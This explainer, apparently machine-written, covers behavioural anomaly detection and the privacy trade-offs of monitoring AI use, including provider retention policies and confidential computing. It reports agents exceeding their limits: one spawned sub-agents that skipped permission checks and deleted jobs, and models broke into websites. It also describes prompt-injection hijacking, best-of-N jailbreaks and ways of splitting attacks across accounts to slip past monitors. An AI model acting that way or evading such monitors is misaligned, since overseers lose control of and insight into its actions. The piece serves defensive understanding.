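# Detecting abnormal behaviour without profiling the people an AI system protects

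## What a behavioural baseline is and whose data it takes

Anomaly detection finds attacks, faults and misuse by looking for behaviour that differs from normal. Software compares each new event with a baseline, which is a statistical description of normal behaviour. If the event is far enough from the baseline, it counts as an anomaly and the software flags it, whether or not it did any harm. For example, working through the night before an audit is an anomaly for a clerk who doesn't usually do so, as is a thief's use of the clerk's password when it departs from the clerk's normal behaviour.

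Older security tools look for the signatures of past attacks, so they miss new ones until somebody updates the list. *What is Anomaly Detection?*, an explainer from the security vendor Bitdefender, points out that anomaly detection fills this gap because it needs only a description of usual behaviour. That description requires records of usual behaviour, and nearly all of those records come from people who have done nothing wrong.

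AI has widened the range of places where this matters. An AI company may watch how customers use its models, and an employer may watch the AI agents it gives to staff. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks, such as answering mail, with little supervision. The overseer is whoever runs the monitoring and acts on the results. The monitor is the software that reads the activity and selects what to flag, and it is often an AI model itself.

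### Denning's model

Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at the research institute SRI International, gave the method its classic form in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She hypothesised that exploiting a weakness in a computer system involves using it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal an intruder. A person with a stolen password might log in at an odd hour or from an odd place and then browse through directories, whereas the account's owner would have gone straight to work on a program.

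The model starts from audit records. Each one states who acted, what they did, to which file or program, whether an error followed, what resources the action used, and when. From these records the system builds profiles, and a profile sums up one measure of one subject's behaviour, such as logins per day. In one of Denning's statistical tests the profile holds only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ (the typical distance from the mean), and the system flags a new value x when

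|x − μ| > dσ

for some chosen number d. A larger d means fewer flags. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, guarantees that at most 1/d² of values lie that far out, so with d = 4 at most one normal observation in 16 triggers a flag. For measurements that follow a bell curve the share is far smaller, about one in 16,000.

The subjects are mostly users, so a typical profile describes a named person. Denning also allowed for group profiles. In both cases, the system has to identify who produced a record before it can pick a profile to compare it with.

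SRI built the idea into a working system called NIDES, whose statistical component learns what is normal for individual users, groups, remote computers and the system as a whole. SRI designed the profiles to use as little storage as possible while keeping enough information to compare new behaviour with the norm. An overseer can therefore discard many of the raw events after summarising them, but a user's profile still describes how that person behaves.

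### From intruders to employees

The commercial version got its name from the market research firm Gartner, which published a guide to "user behavior analytics" in August 2014. According to Veriato's *The Rise of User Behavior Analytics*, the market for tools that detect insider threats, targeted attacks and financial fraud had been largely undefined until Gartner's guide defined it. A year later Gartner added "entity" to the name, making it UEBA. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* explains that UEBA tools also monitor servers, routers and other devices. Gartner's *Market Guide for UEBA* (2018) excluded products that only monitor employees. The products it covered compare each user's activity with that user's own profile and with the profiles of peers.

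Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics* describes how a current product, Microsoft Sentinel, makes such a comparison. The software copies user details from the staff directory, checks each action against the past behaviour of the user, their peers and the whole organisation, and gives the action a score from 0 to 10. An analyst can search, for example, for every failed sign-in from a country that is new for the user and rare among their peers. Sentinel identifies peers by their shared security groups and mailing lists, among other things. It gives small groups more weight, so a shared five-person project list counts for more than the all-staff list. It stores up to twenty ranked peers for each user, which creates a record of who works closely with whom as a by-product of detecting intruders.

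The inputs can include much more than sign-ins. *Employees as Risks* (Christl, 2024), a study for the Vienna research institute Cracked Labs, examines the documentation and marketing of several vendors, chiefly Forcepoint and Microsoft. Between them, the products can draw on file access, web visits and searches, email, chat, calls, door badges, performance reviews, and keyboard and screen activity. Microsoft Sentinel can use up to seven years of records. Forcepoint offered to assess whether an employee was in financial distress, and Microsoft's insider-risk software can single out employees who were demoted or received poor reviews.

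Christl's evidence shows what employers could do with these products, but little about what they actually do. Customers can limit the tools to a few employees with sensitive access, or replace names with pseudonyms, which are stable codes that let software link events while the name is kept elsewhere. Christl accepts that firms must defend themselves against attack and that the law requires this in several ways, but objects to how easily security monitoring can be extended to other purposes. One of the study's examples is a 2020 job advertisement in which Amazon sought an intelligence analyst to use company data on topics including "labor organizing threats". Amazon took the advertisement down after Christl drew attention to it, then reposted it without the most problematic phrases.

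### A firm with 10,000 agents

Suppose a firm gives each of its 10,000 employees an AI agent that handles mail and files. The firm's security team is the overseer. It wants to catch hijacked agents and stolen accounts, and has no interest in which employees are slow, unhappy or looking for another job.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how an attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting instructions in an email, file or website that looks like ordinary material for its task. The agent may follow these instructions because it receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. CAISI tested an older Anthropic model, from October 2024. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack that testers wrote for that model worked 81% of the time. Attackers still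 use this method. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on messages that contain a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant.

An attacker using a stolen account signs in with a valid password, and none of their actions has to break a rule. The overseer can detect the theft only from a change in how the account is used, such as a sign-in from an unusual country or at an unusual hour, or access to files that the employee never opens.

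To find either one, the team collects events, turns them into features (numbers that software can compare), fits a baseline, scores new events against it, sets a threshold and reviews whatever crosses it. For example, an accountant's agent might open an average of 40 files a day over two months, with a standard deviation of 12, and then open 130 on a Tuesday. Its score is (130 − 40) / 12 = 7.5, which is above a threshold of 4, so the monitor flags it. An analyst then looks at what the agent opened. The flag was a false alarm if the files are invoices and the quarter ends the next day, but probably not if the agent mailed the largest files to an address that nobody at the firm has ever used.

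Each step uses different records about the employees:

| Step | What happens at the firm | Employee records in use |
|---|---|---|
| Collect events | Software logs sign-ins, file access and messages | Account, time, place, device, file names, correspondents; message text too, if the firm stores it |
| Choose features | The team picks measures, such as files opened per day or the share of mail to new addresses | The same events, grouped by employee or agent |
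| Fit the baseline | Software works out the usual range of each measure | Weeks or months of history, for one employee or pooled for a department |
| Score new events | Software compares today's numbers with the baseline | Today's events, the stored baseline and sometimes a list of peers |
| Set the threshold | The team decides how unusual is unusual enough | Past scores, and past flags that analysts have marked as real or false |
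| Review flags | An analyst works out what happened | Recent activity of the flagged employee and agent, often with the text of messages and files |

The monitor collects data on all 10,000 employees, though this can be limited to basic details. A review covers only the few employees whose accounts or agents the monitor has flagged, but it can include reading their mail.

Microsoft already offers a product that learns a baseline of an AI agent's normal activity and flags the agent when it tries to access unfamiliar resources, signs in far more often than usual, or tries and fails to access something it isn't authorised to use. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user already rated as risky, so a person's risk rating affects the agent's. An administrator reviewing a flag can mark the agent safe, which tells the system to stop flagging similar activity, or dismiss the risk if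 the behaviour was unusual but harmless and similar cases should still be flagged. Microsoft keeps these detections for up to 90 days.

### Two ways of being wrong

Two numbers describe how well a monitor does its job:

detection rate = flagged targets ÷ all targets

false alarm rate = flagged harmless cases ÷ all harmless cases

A target here is anything the monitoring is meant to find, such as an attacker, a stolen account or a hijacked agent. If attackers hijack 20 of the firm's agents in a year and the monitor flags 15, the detection rate is 75%. If it also flags 50 out of every 10,000 harmless agent-days, the false alarm rate is 0.5%. When harmless days vastly outnumber hijackings, even this low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

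Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Lowering the threshold generally raises both. An attacker who makes the accountant's agent open 30 extra files a day scores 2.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 4 misses the attack. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches it but also flags the accountant's busier weeks. The detection rate is harder to measure in practice because nobody can count unnoticed hijackings.

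Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed anomalies, and vice versa. To reduce both, the overseer usually needs a better feature or more context, which is why overseers tend to ask for more data.

### Content, metadata and the link between events

Content is what a message, prompt or file contains. Metadata is information about it, such as who sent it, when and from where, and which files the agent opened. The link is what lets software treat separate events as the work of one account or actor, such as an account number, session code or pseudonym.

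The audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant records metadata: which user interacted with Copilot, when and where, and references to the files and sites the assistant accessed. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the log omits the text of prompts and responses by design, just as it omits the subject line and body of an email. That text may still exist elsewhere, and a separate Microsoft tool tries to retrieve the chat behind a logged event. An overseer's promise to log "only metadata" therefore covers only that log, and employees would need to know what else the firm can retrieve by using it.

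OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, also includes some safeguards for content. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that holds chat history opt-in, and requires the event to include a conversation identifier whenever one is available, so that software can link the messages of a conversation. An earlier version, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts to let its operator turn the capture off, partly for data privacy.

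Some attacks are visible only through this link, which is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail. Bitdefender gives the example of failed logins spread over many accounts, where each failure is unremarkable but together they are an attempt to guess passwords. At the example firm, an agent that sends one file a night to the same outside address might pass every nightly check, but linking thirty nights of records would expose it. Those linked records would also show when an employee works, who they write to, and whether they have been in touch with a clinic or a trade union, even if the records contained no content and used a pseudonym instead of a name.

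Chan notes in *Visibility into AI Agents* that companies running agents for users tend to have access to all the agents' inputs and outputs, and that information about an agent's actions can reveal a great deal about its user. Chan suggests that in some cases it may be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs. For the firm, a record that an agent called the payments system at three in the morning could justify a closer look before anybody has read a message.

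### Protected people, targets and bystanders

The 10,000 employees are the protected people, those the monitoring is supposed to keep safe. Bystanders are all the other people in the data, such as customers, job applicants, or an employee's doctor or spouse, who wrote to somebody whose agent reads the mail. Most bystanders will not know that the firm monitors anything, and they have no say in it.

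The overseer can't collect data on the targets alone, because a thief in a stolen account acts under the employee's name, and a hijacked agent carries out the attacker's instructions in the same mailbox as its ordinary work, sometimes in the same minute. Until the monitor has told the two apart, any record of the target is also a record of the employee. The distinction is even harder to draw with software aimed at insider threats. Any employee may turn out to be the target, so performance reviews and signs of discontent start to look relevant. The example firm needs neither to search for hijacked agents.

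People who build and study monitoring disagree about how much of this an overseer may record. Some argue that the overseer should keep the records and link them by account, because patient attackers can be detected only by looking across many events. Others would let software read everything, provided that staff see only what it flags. A third group argues that an overseer can catch hijacked agents and stolen accounts without storing a profile of any employee.

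## The case for keeping and linking records

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, made record-keeping a condition of using its most capable ones. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for 30 days on every platform that offers these models. The first two covered models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5 only to approved partners.

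Most users would have noticed no difference, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule was aimed at organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic had promised not to store their prompts and responses after processing a request. The analyst firm Forrester pointed out in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode these agreements for all traffic to the new models, with no way to opt out. Customers could keep the old terms only by staying with other models.

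The change had been coming since at least the spring. In a 2 April update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, Anthropic (2026) said it had finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards.

### Attacks that no single request reveals

Anthropic mainly argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, where an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic adds that its software can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only by analyzing many requests together.

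OpenAI agrees about the problem, though it doesn't think it needs to hold readable records itself. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters an example that appears in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. Plenty of people have an innocent reason to ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for a break-in.

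The other argument is that linked records help catch attackers who use stolen credentials, such as a password or an API key (the code that lets a customer's software use a model). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report on ai.rud.is, draws attention to this argument. Anthropic had seen attackers use a customer's account or key against that customer's own systems, data and employees, and had caught several of them only by looking across many requests. These were real attacks, though "several" is vague, and the customers whose records Anthropic searched were also the victims.

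Anthropic put the argument most strongly in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. An attacker can split sophisticated misuse into many tasks and spread them over different accounts, so Anthropic considers it "not sufficient" for software to check each interaction separately and then delete the data immediately. The overseer has to store the data long enough to compare events across time and accounts.

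According to Axios, the company predicted in the August risk report that the rule would be "unpopular" among customers used to having nothing stored. It also thought the rule could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

### How much linking adds

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why an overseer would accept that drawback. Suppose a monitor gives every request a suspicion score. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of malicious requests follow a bell curve with the same spread but an average of 0.5. The two curves overlap so much that a randomly chosen harmless request would score higher than a randomly chosen malicious one about 36% of the time.

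An attacker sends 100 malicious requests. The overseer is willing to flag 0.1% of the harmless customers who send 100 requests.

Take first a monitor that tests each request alone and flags a customer if any request scores above a threshold t. A harmless customer has 100 chances to cross the threshold by accident, so the chance for each request can be only about

0.001 / 100 = 0.00001

On a bell curve, this puts t at about 4.265. A malicious request starts from an average of 0.5, so it has to land 4.265 − 0.5 = 3.765 standard deviations above its own average. The chance of that is about 0.000083. The chance that at least one of the attacker's 100 requests crosses the threshold is

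1 − (1 − 0.000083)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.008

so the monitor catches about 0.8% of attackers.

Now suppose that the monitor links the requests and adds up their scores. The average total is 100 × 0 = 0 for a harmless customer and 100 × 0.5 = 50 for an attacker. The random variation partly cancels out, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent scores grows only with the square root of their number. For both totals it is √100 = 10. Since 0.1% of a bell curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average, the threshold for the total is 3.09 × 10 = 30.9. The attacker's average total is

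(50 − 30.9) / 10 = 1.91

standard deviations above that threshold, and about 97% of a bell curve lies above a point that far below its average. The monitor therefore catches about 97% of attackers, with the same scores and the same false alarm rate as before.

For n requests the detection rate is Φ(0.5√n − 3.09), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The benefit of linking depends heavily on how many requests there are to link:

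| Malicious requests from one attacker | Caught by testing each alone | Caught by testing the linked sum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 7% |
| 25 | 0.7% | 28% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 97% |

Real attackers would be harder to catch than this one, who sends only malicious requests. If only 20 of the 100 requests are malicious, the average total falls to 10 and the monitor catches about 2% of such accounts. An attacker can also spread the 100 requests over ten accounts, each of which then has only a 7% chance of being flagged. That gives Anthropic a good reason to compare accounts, but doing so requires a more intrusive kind of link. A separate code for each account won't show that the ten belong to the same attacker, so the overseer needs other clues, such as a shared payment card, a shared network address or similar prompts.

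Linking records also adds up harmless oddities. A security tester who breaks into systems with the owner's permission might average a score of 0.3 per request. After 100 requests, the tester's total averages 30, just below the threshold, and the monitor flags about 46% of such testers.

### What names and readable text add

The calculation uses no names, and no text once the monitor has scored a request. The monitor could score each request on arrival, add the score to a running total stored under a pseudonym, and delete the prompt. The statistics therefore support linking requests under a pseudonym, but keeping readable prompts, or knowing whose they are, needs a separate justification.

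One reason to keep the text is that the overseer can recheck it later with a better monitor or a new question, whereas a running total is only as good as the monitor that produced it. ai.rud.is describes a case from the risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic failed to apply its filters for biological weapons requests to the work of about 50,000 outside contractors, who gave feedback on its models. The fault also switched off the log of suspicious requests. The contractors had about 133 million exchanges with the models during this period. Because Anthropic still had transcripts, it could run a newer model over them. Excluding authorised testing, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Deleting the text on arrival would have made this check impossible, and a 30-day store would have covered only the last month of the gap.

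In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but the company has no record to confirm this.

Both cases come from Anthropic's own operations. They show that records help an investigation, but they don't show how often a zero-retention customer's records would help. Records also don't help until somebody examines them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same report, thezvi (2026) objects that Anthropic ran a test in which its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites on three occasions. The company noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records.

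Readable text also helps to clear false alarms. Suppose 10,000 harmless customers and five attackers each send 100 requests. With the linked test above, the monitor flags about ten harmless customers and all or nearly all of the attackers, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. A score can't distinguish a security tester from an attacker, but a prompt that mentions a contract with the system's owner might. Anthropic says human reviewers still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Reviewers need to read only the flagged accounts, but nobody knows in advance which those will be, so the overseer wants to keep everyone's text for a while.

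Names matter mainly for enforcement. An overseer can suspend an account that it knows only by a code. But it has to know which firm to warn when somebody steals the firm's key, and it has to know something about a banned attacker to keep them from opening a new account. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report covers suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and a network of fake dating apps, and identifying operators like these takes more than a score. All of this happens after an account is flagged, so the overseer could store names separately and look one up only when it has a reason to.

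### Who may read the records

Anthropic's rules on access follow some of this logic. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers can do so, through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something. A log records every access, and reviewers can't suppress or alter it. Anthropic deletes the data automatically after 30 days, unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. The company says it won't use the data to train models.

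According to Forrester, the technical white paper *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review* covers the uses of the data, the safeguards and the circumstances in which Anthropic keeps data beyond 30 days. The stated aims include catching new kinds of attack and reducing false alarms.

The exceptions have drawn criticism, and their wording has loosened since the launch. A copy of the original text circulated with a forum post by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. It allowed access only if Anthropic's systems had flagged a conversation for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing, and it included a promise of tools that would stop reviewers from copying or exporting anything. It exempted data from deletion only if the data was part of a safety investigation or the law required keeping it. The current page makes a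 flag enough to exempt data from deletion and omits the promise about copying. Anthropic's separate *Covered Models* page still refers to a safety investigation, so customers can't be sure which test applies.

Anthropic's general policy lets it keep flagged material for up to two years, much longer than 30 days, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the AI newsletter The Batch. The article adds that Anthropic hasn't disclosed its criteria for calling something unsafe or published an independent audit of the design. Customers therefore can't predict which of their prompts Anthropic will flag. Security teams are probably at the greatest risk of being flagged, since their ordinary work looks most like an attack.

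### Customers who declined

The security chiefs of the technology companies Databricks and Stripe endorsed the policy at its launch, in statements that Anthropic published. But Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule. According to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, Microsoft worried that a rival might see customer data or corporate details during an investigation. Microsoft sells software that can search years of employee records for insider threats, so it probably objected more to who would hold the records than to keeping them.

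The same concern arose among customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies. InfoQ (2026) reports that with every earlier Claude model on Bedrock, prompts and responses stayed inside Amazon's systems. To use Fable 5, customers had to agree to send both to Anthropic. The security analysts at Securosis argued that this left Bedrock as little more than Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Amazon has since changed the arrangement for the next version, Fable 5.1, so that it keeps the data and its own staff carry out the reviews, according to the copy of its announcement in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*.

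For some professions the difficulty is legal. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This* (2026), the attorney Richard Lutkus accepts that restricted access and a permanent log offer some protection, but says they are not equivalent to zero retention. A lawyer who gives Fable 5 a privileged document leaves a copy with another company for at least a month, and has a duty to understand that risk beforehand.

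The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests the reasoning of AI models with puzzles, had a different reason to refuse. Its tests work only if the models haven't seen the puzzles before, so the ARC Prize testing policy requires every company whose models it tests to agree to zero data retention. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from The Batch, reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 but offered to publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also held back their private questions, so a policy meant to make the model safer made its abilities harder for outsiders to measure.

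It's hard to say how much business Anthropic lost because of the retention rule. The Batch reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of it, and thezvi mentions relatively low adoption. But the model was also expensive, its safeguards blocked some legitimate questions, and a US government export order forced Anthropic to withdraw it from 12 June, three days after launch, until 1 July. Anthropic's own account is better evidence that the rule mattered. After talking to more than 100 customers, the company said they generally understood the security value of keeping data, but many, particularly in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms.

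### Where the policy stands

The default minimum retention period is still thirty days. The policy now covers six models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November 2026. On 1 September, however, the company announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Until it is ready, eligible organisations can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal business applications. The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

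*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the announcement as a reversal, which is accurate about who holds the data. Anthropic hasn't withdrawn its argument that detection requires stored and linked records, since the new system also analyses activity over time. For the transition, though, it has agreed to do without stored records it described as essential in August. Its classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, and it can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

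## The case for letting software read what staff cannot

Many of the objections to Anthropic's 30-day rule concerned who would hold and read the records. Some people who design monitoring reason that if the harm comes from human readers and the provider's custody of the records, a monitor may look across as many sessions as necessary, as long as the provider's staff can't see what it reads.

Who holds the data matters even when staff behave well, because a court can order a company to hand over whatever it has. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which compelled the company to produce 20 million user chats. A promise that staff won't read conversations does not protect them from such an order. Customers also raised a more mundane concern with Anthropic, that letting another company hold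 their data meant notifying all their own customers and updating contracts.

In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that technical barriers can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone, without making human access routine. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such barriers and so has a stake in this conclusion, but also lists unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

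### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed a system of this kind called Private Safety Processing. Suppose the firm with 10,000 agents runs them on an OpenAI model. An agent sends a prompt, the model answers, and OpenAI's existing software checks that one exchange. The text goes into storage that the firm controls, and OpenAI keeps no copy. OpenAI was also developing a second option, in which it stores the text but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff don't have them.

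The new monitor reads related exchanges together. OpenAI wants it to catch people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. OpenAI is also concerned about agents that go wrong without any attacker, for example by continuing to act after the user tells them to stop.

When the monitor finds something, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI's staff still can't open the conversation. The firm investigates using the text in its own storage. It can choose what to share with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help investigate confirmed abuse.

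The preview didn't explain how this would work against an attacker who spreads requests over accounts at several firms. Those firms' records would sit in separate clouds, and OpenAI didn't say whether the monitor could compare records across customers.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper. Its developer documentation now treats the system as an existing option and cites the white paper. Customers need OpenAI's approval and must set up their own storage.

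By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days. The documentation describes three other arrangements for customers whom OpenAI has approved for stricter terms:

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Can OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | No |
| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, formerly "Eyes Off" | OpenAI, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it |
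| Safety Retention | OpenAI, if its software flags the text as a possible violation | Yes |

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after giving written notice, so the customer doesn't have the final say over which retention option applies. OpenAI can impose safety retention only if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, but the documentation sets no such condition for private retention.

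Private retention may also protect customers less than the August preview suggested. OpenAI had said customers would control the keys to any text it stored for them. The documentation mentions encryption but doesn't specify who holds the keys, and the exception for legal requirements suggests OpenAI may be able to read the text. If it can, a court order like the one in the New York Times case could cover these records too.

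The one exception to all the arrangements is for images that OpenAI's software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these images and staff review them, because US law requires the company to report apparent cases.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. It opened the public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

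Prompts and responses go into the customer's own cloud account. Automated systems then analyse a rolling window of recent traffic, looking for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. When they find a pattern, they create an alert called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the customer can collect the alert from storage or feed it into existing security software.

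Pogorelec gives an example of the attacks that such a system might catch. In an operation against about 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Customers of Amazon Bedrock or of Claude on Google Cloud get a slightly different arrangement, in which the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data stays within its systems. Support for Microsoft's equivalent is still to come. Organisations have to apply, and Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing the form doesn't guarantee access.

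The two systems are alike in most respects:

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In OpenAI's documentation, for approved customers | Public beta, for eligible customers |
| Where the text is | Customer's storage; under private retention, OpenAI's | Customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Customer, according to the August preview | Customer |
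| What the monitor reads | Related prompts and responses | A rolling window of prompts and responses |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| What the provider's staff receive | Category and severity | Not specified in the September announcement |
| Who investigates | Customer | Customer |
| How to appeal | Customer can send OpenAI evidence | Not specified in the September announcement |

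In the September design, customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review were options that customers had to switch on separately. Pogorelec reports that in the beta, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot review the conversations.

Large customers were pleased. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Wells Fargo helped to design the system, so its opinion is not independent, but a heavily regulated bank did find the arrangement acceptable.

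The two companies had seemed further apart a week earlier. In *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a report by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since largely accepted OpenAI's approach. Gogia also noted that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. In these products, "zero retention" therefore means that the customer keeps the text instead of the provider.

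### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption protects stored text, but a monitor has to decrypt the text to read it. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine could copy the decrypted text from its memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the monitor in a protected area of memory, which the processor encrypts with keys that the machine's operator can't obtain.

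The customer also needs to know which program is running there. Remote attestation provides the answer, in five steps:

1. The hardware computes a hash *h* of the program as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and any change to the program produces a different one.
2. The customer's software sends a fresh random number *n*, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The hardware signs *h*, *n* and the program's public encryption key *p*, using a secret key that the chip's maker vouches for.
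4. The customer's software checks the signature and the number, then looks for *h* on its list of acceptable programs.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the prompt with *p*. Only the program in the protected area can decrypt it.

*Private Inference*, a product page from Phala, which sells this kind of service, describes how customers can check which program is running before they send any data. The check runs on the customer's side and relies on a signature from Intel's hardware, so customers have to trust Intel but don't have to take Phala's word for what is running.

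OpenAI is now trying this with its own models. On 25 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that prompts and responses stay encrypted while the hardware processes them, and that customers can have the hardware's security independently verified. The product is an early test (alpha) version. OpenAI is adding computing capacity for a wider release but hasn't given a date.

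Private Inference and Private Safety Processing are both part of Private Intelligence, a programme OpenAI introduced on 29 September. Private Inference makes Private Safety Processing more important, because if OpenAI can't read the conversations that pass through its own machines, it can detect misuse only with software that works inside the sealed system or on the customer's copy.

Apple, Google and Meta already run confidential systems for AI, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. The essay distinguishes these systems from end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people at either end of a conversation read it. Users of a private AI cloud still have to trust the hardware maker, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring itself.

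### What the software is looking for

Moving the records doesn't reduce how much the monitor reads. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. The software company MindStudio describes the arrangement as closer to zero data custody than to zero data retention, because Anthropic keeps standing permission to read the data.

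People who favour these systems can reply that the privacy of a conversation depends on what leaves the monitor. Suppose an alert has eight possible categories and four levels of severity. That makes 8 × 4 = 32 possible alerts, so each one carries at most

log₂ 32 = 5 bits

of information, slightly more than it takes to pick one letter of the alphabet. Nobody can reconstruct a legal memo from that. A provider whose staff see only such alerts learns far less than one whose staff can open the text.

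This reply works well for trade secrets but less well for people, because a single bit can reveal whether an employee is pregnant or organising a union. A narrow alert is harmless only if its categories are harmless, so customers need to know what the monitor detects.

Attestation alone can't settle this. A matching hash proves that the approved program is running, but if the provider keeps the code secret, the customer learns only that the program hasn't changed. When the monitor is an AI model, the check must also cover the model and its instructions, because changing one sentence of those instructions could give it a new target. Every update produces a new hash, and the provider will want to update often because attackers change their methods. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and sees verification as the hard part.

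One partial remedy is for a provider to let outside experts inspect each version, without publishing details that would help attackers avoid detection. OpenAI took a step in that direction on 16 November by announcing, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. If their work extends to Private Safety Processing, customers would no longer have to rely on OpenAI's description alone.

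Customers can also run staged attacks and ordinary work through their accounts and see which the monitor flags. This should reveal a monitor that flags too much, but it could easily miss one with a rare trigger that nobody thought to test.

### Acting on an alert without the text

Alerts that reveal little are also hard to act on. In the earlier calculation, about two-thirds of the linked monitor's flags fell on harmless customers. A provider that sees only a category and a severity can't tell which flagged customers are harmless. It can suspend every flagged account, including the harmless ones, or wait while the attackers continue.

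The innocent customers can appeal to OpenAI, but to clear themselves they may have to show the company the text that the system was supposed to keep from it. Only customers who appeal have to disclose anything, though, and they choose what to disclose.

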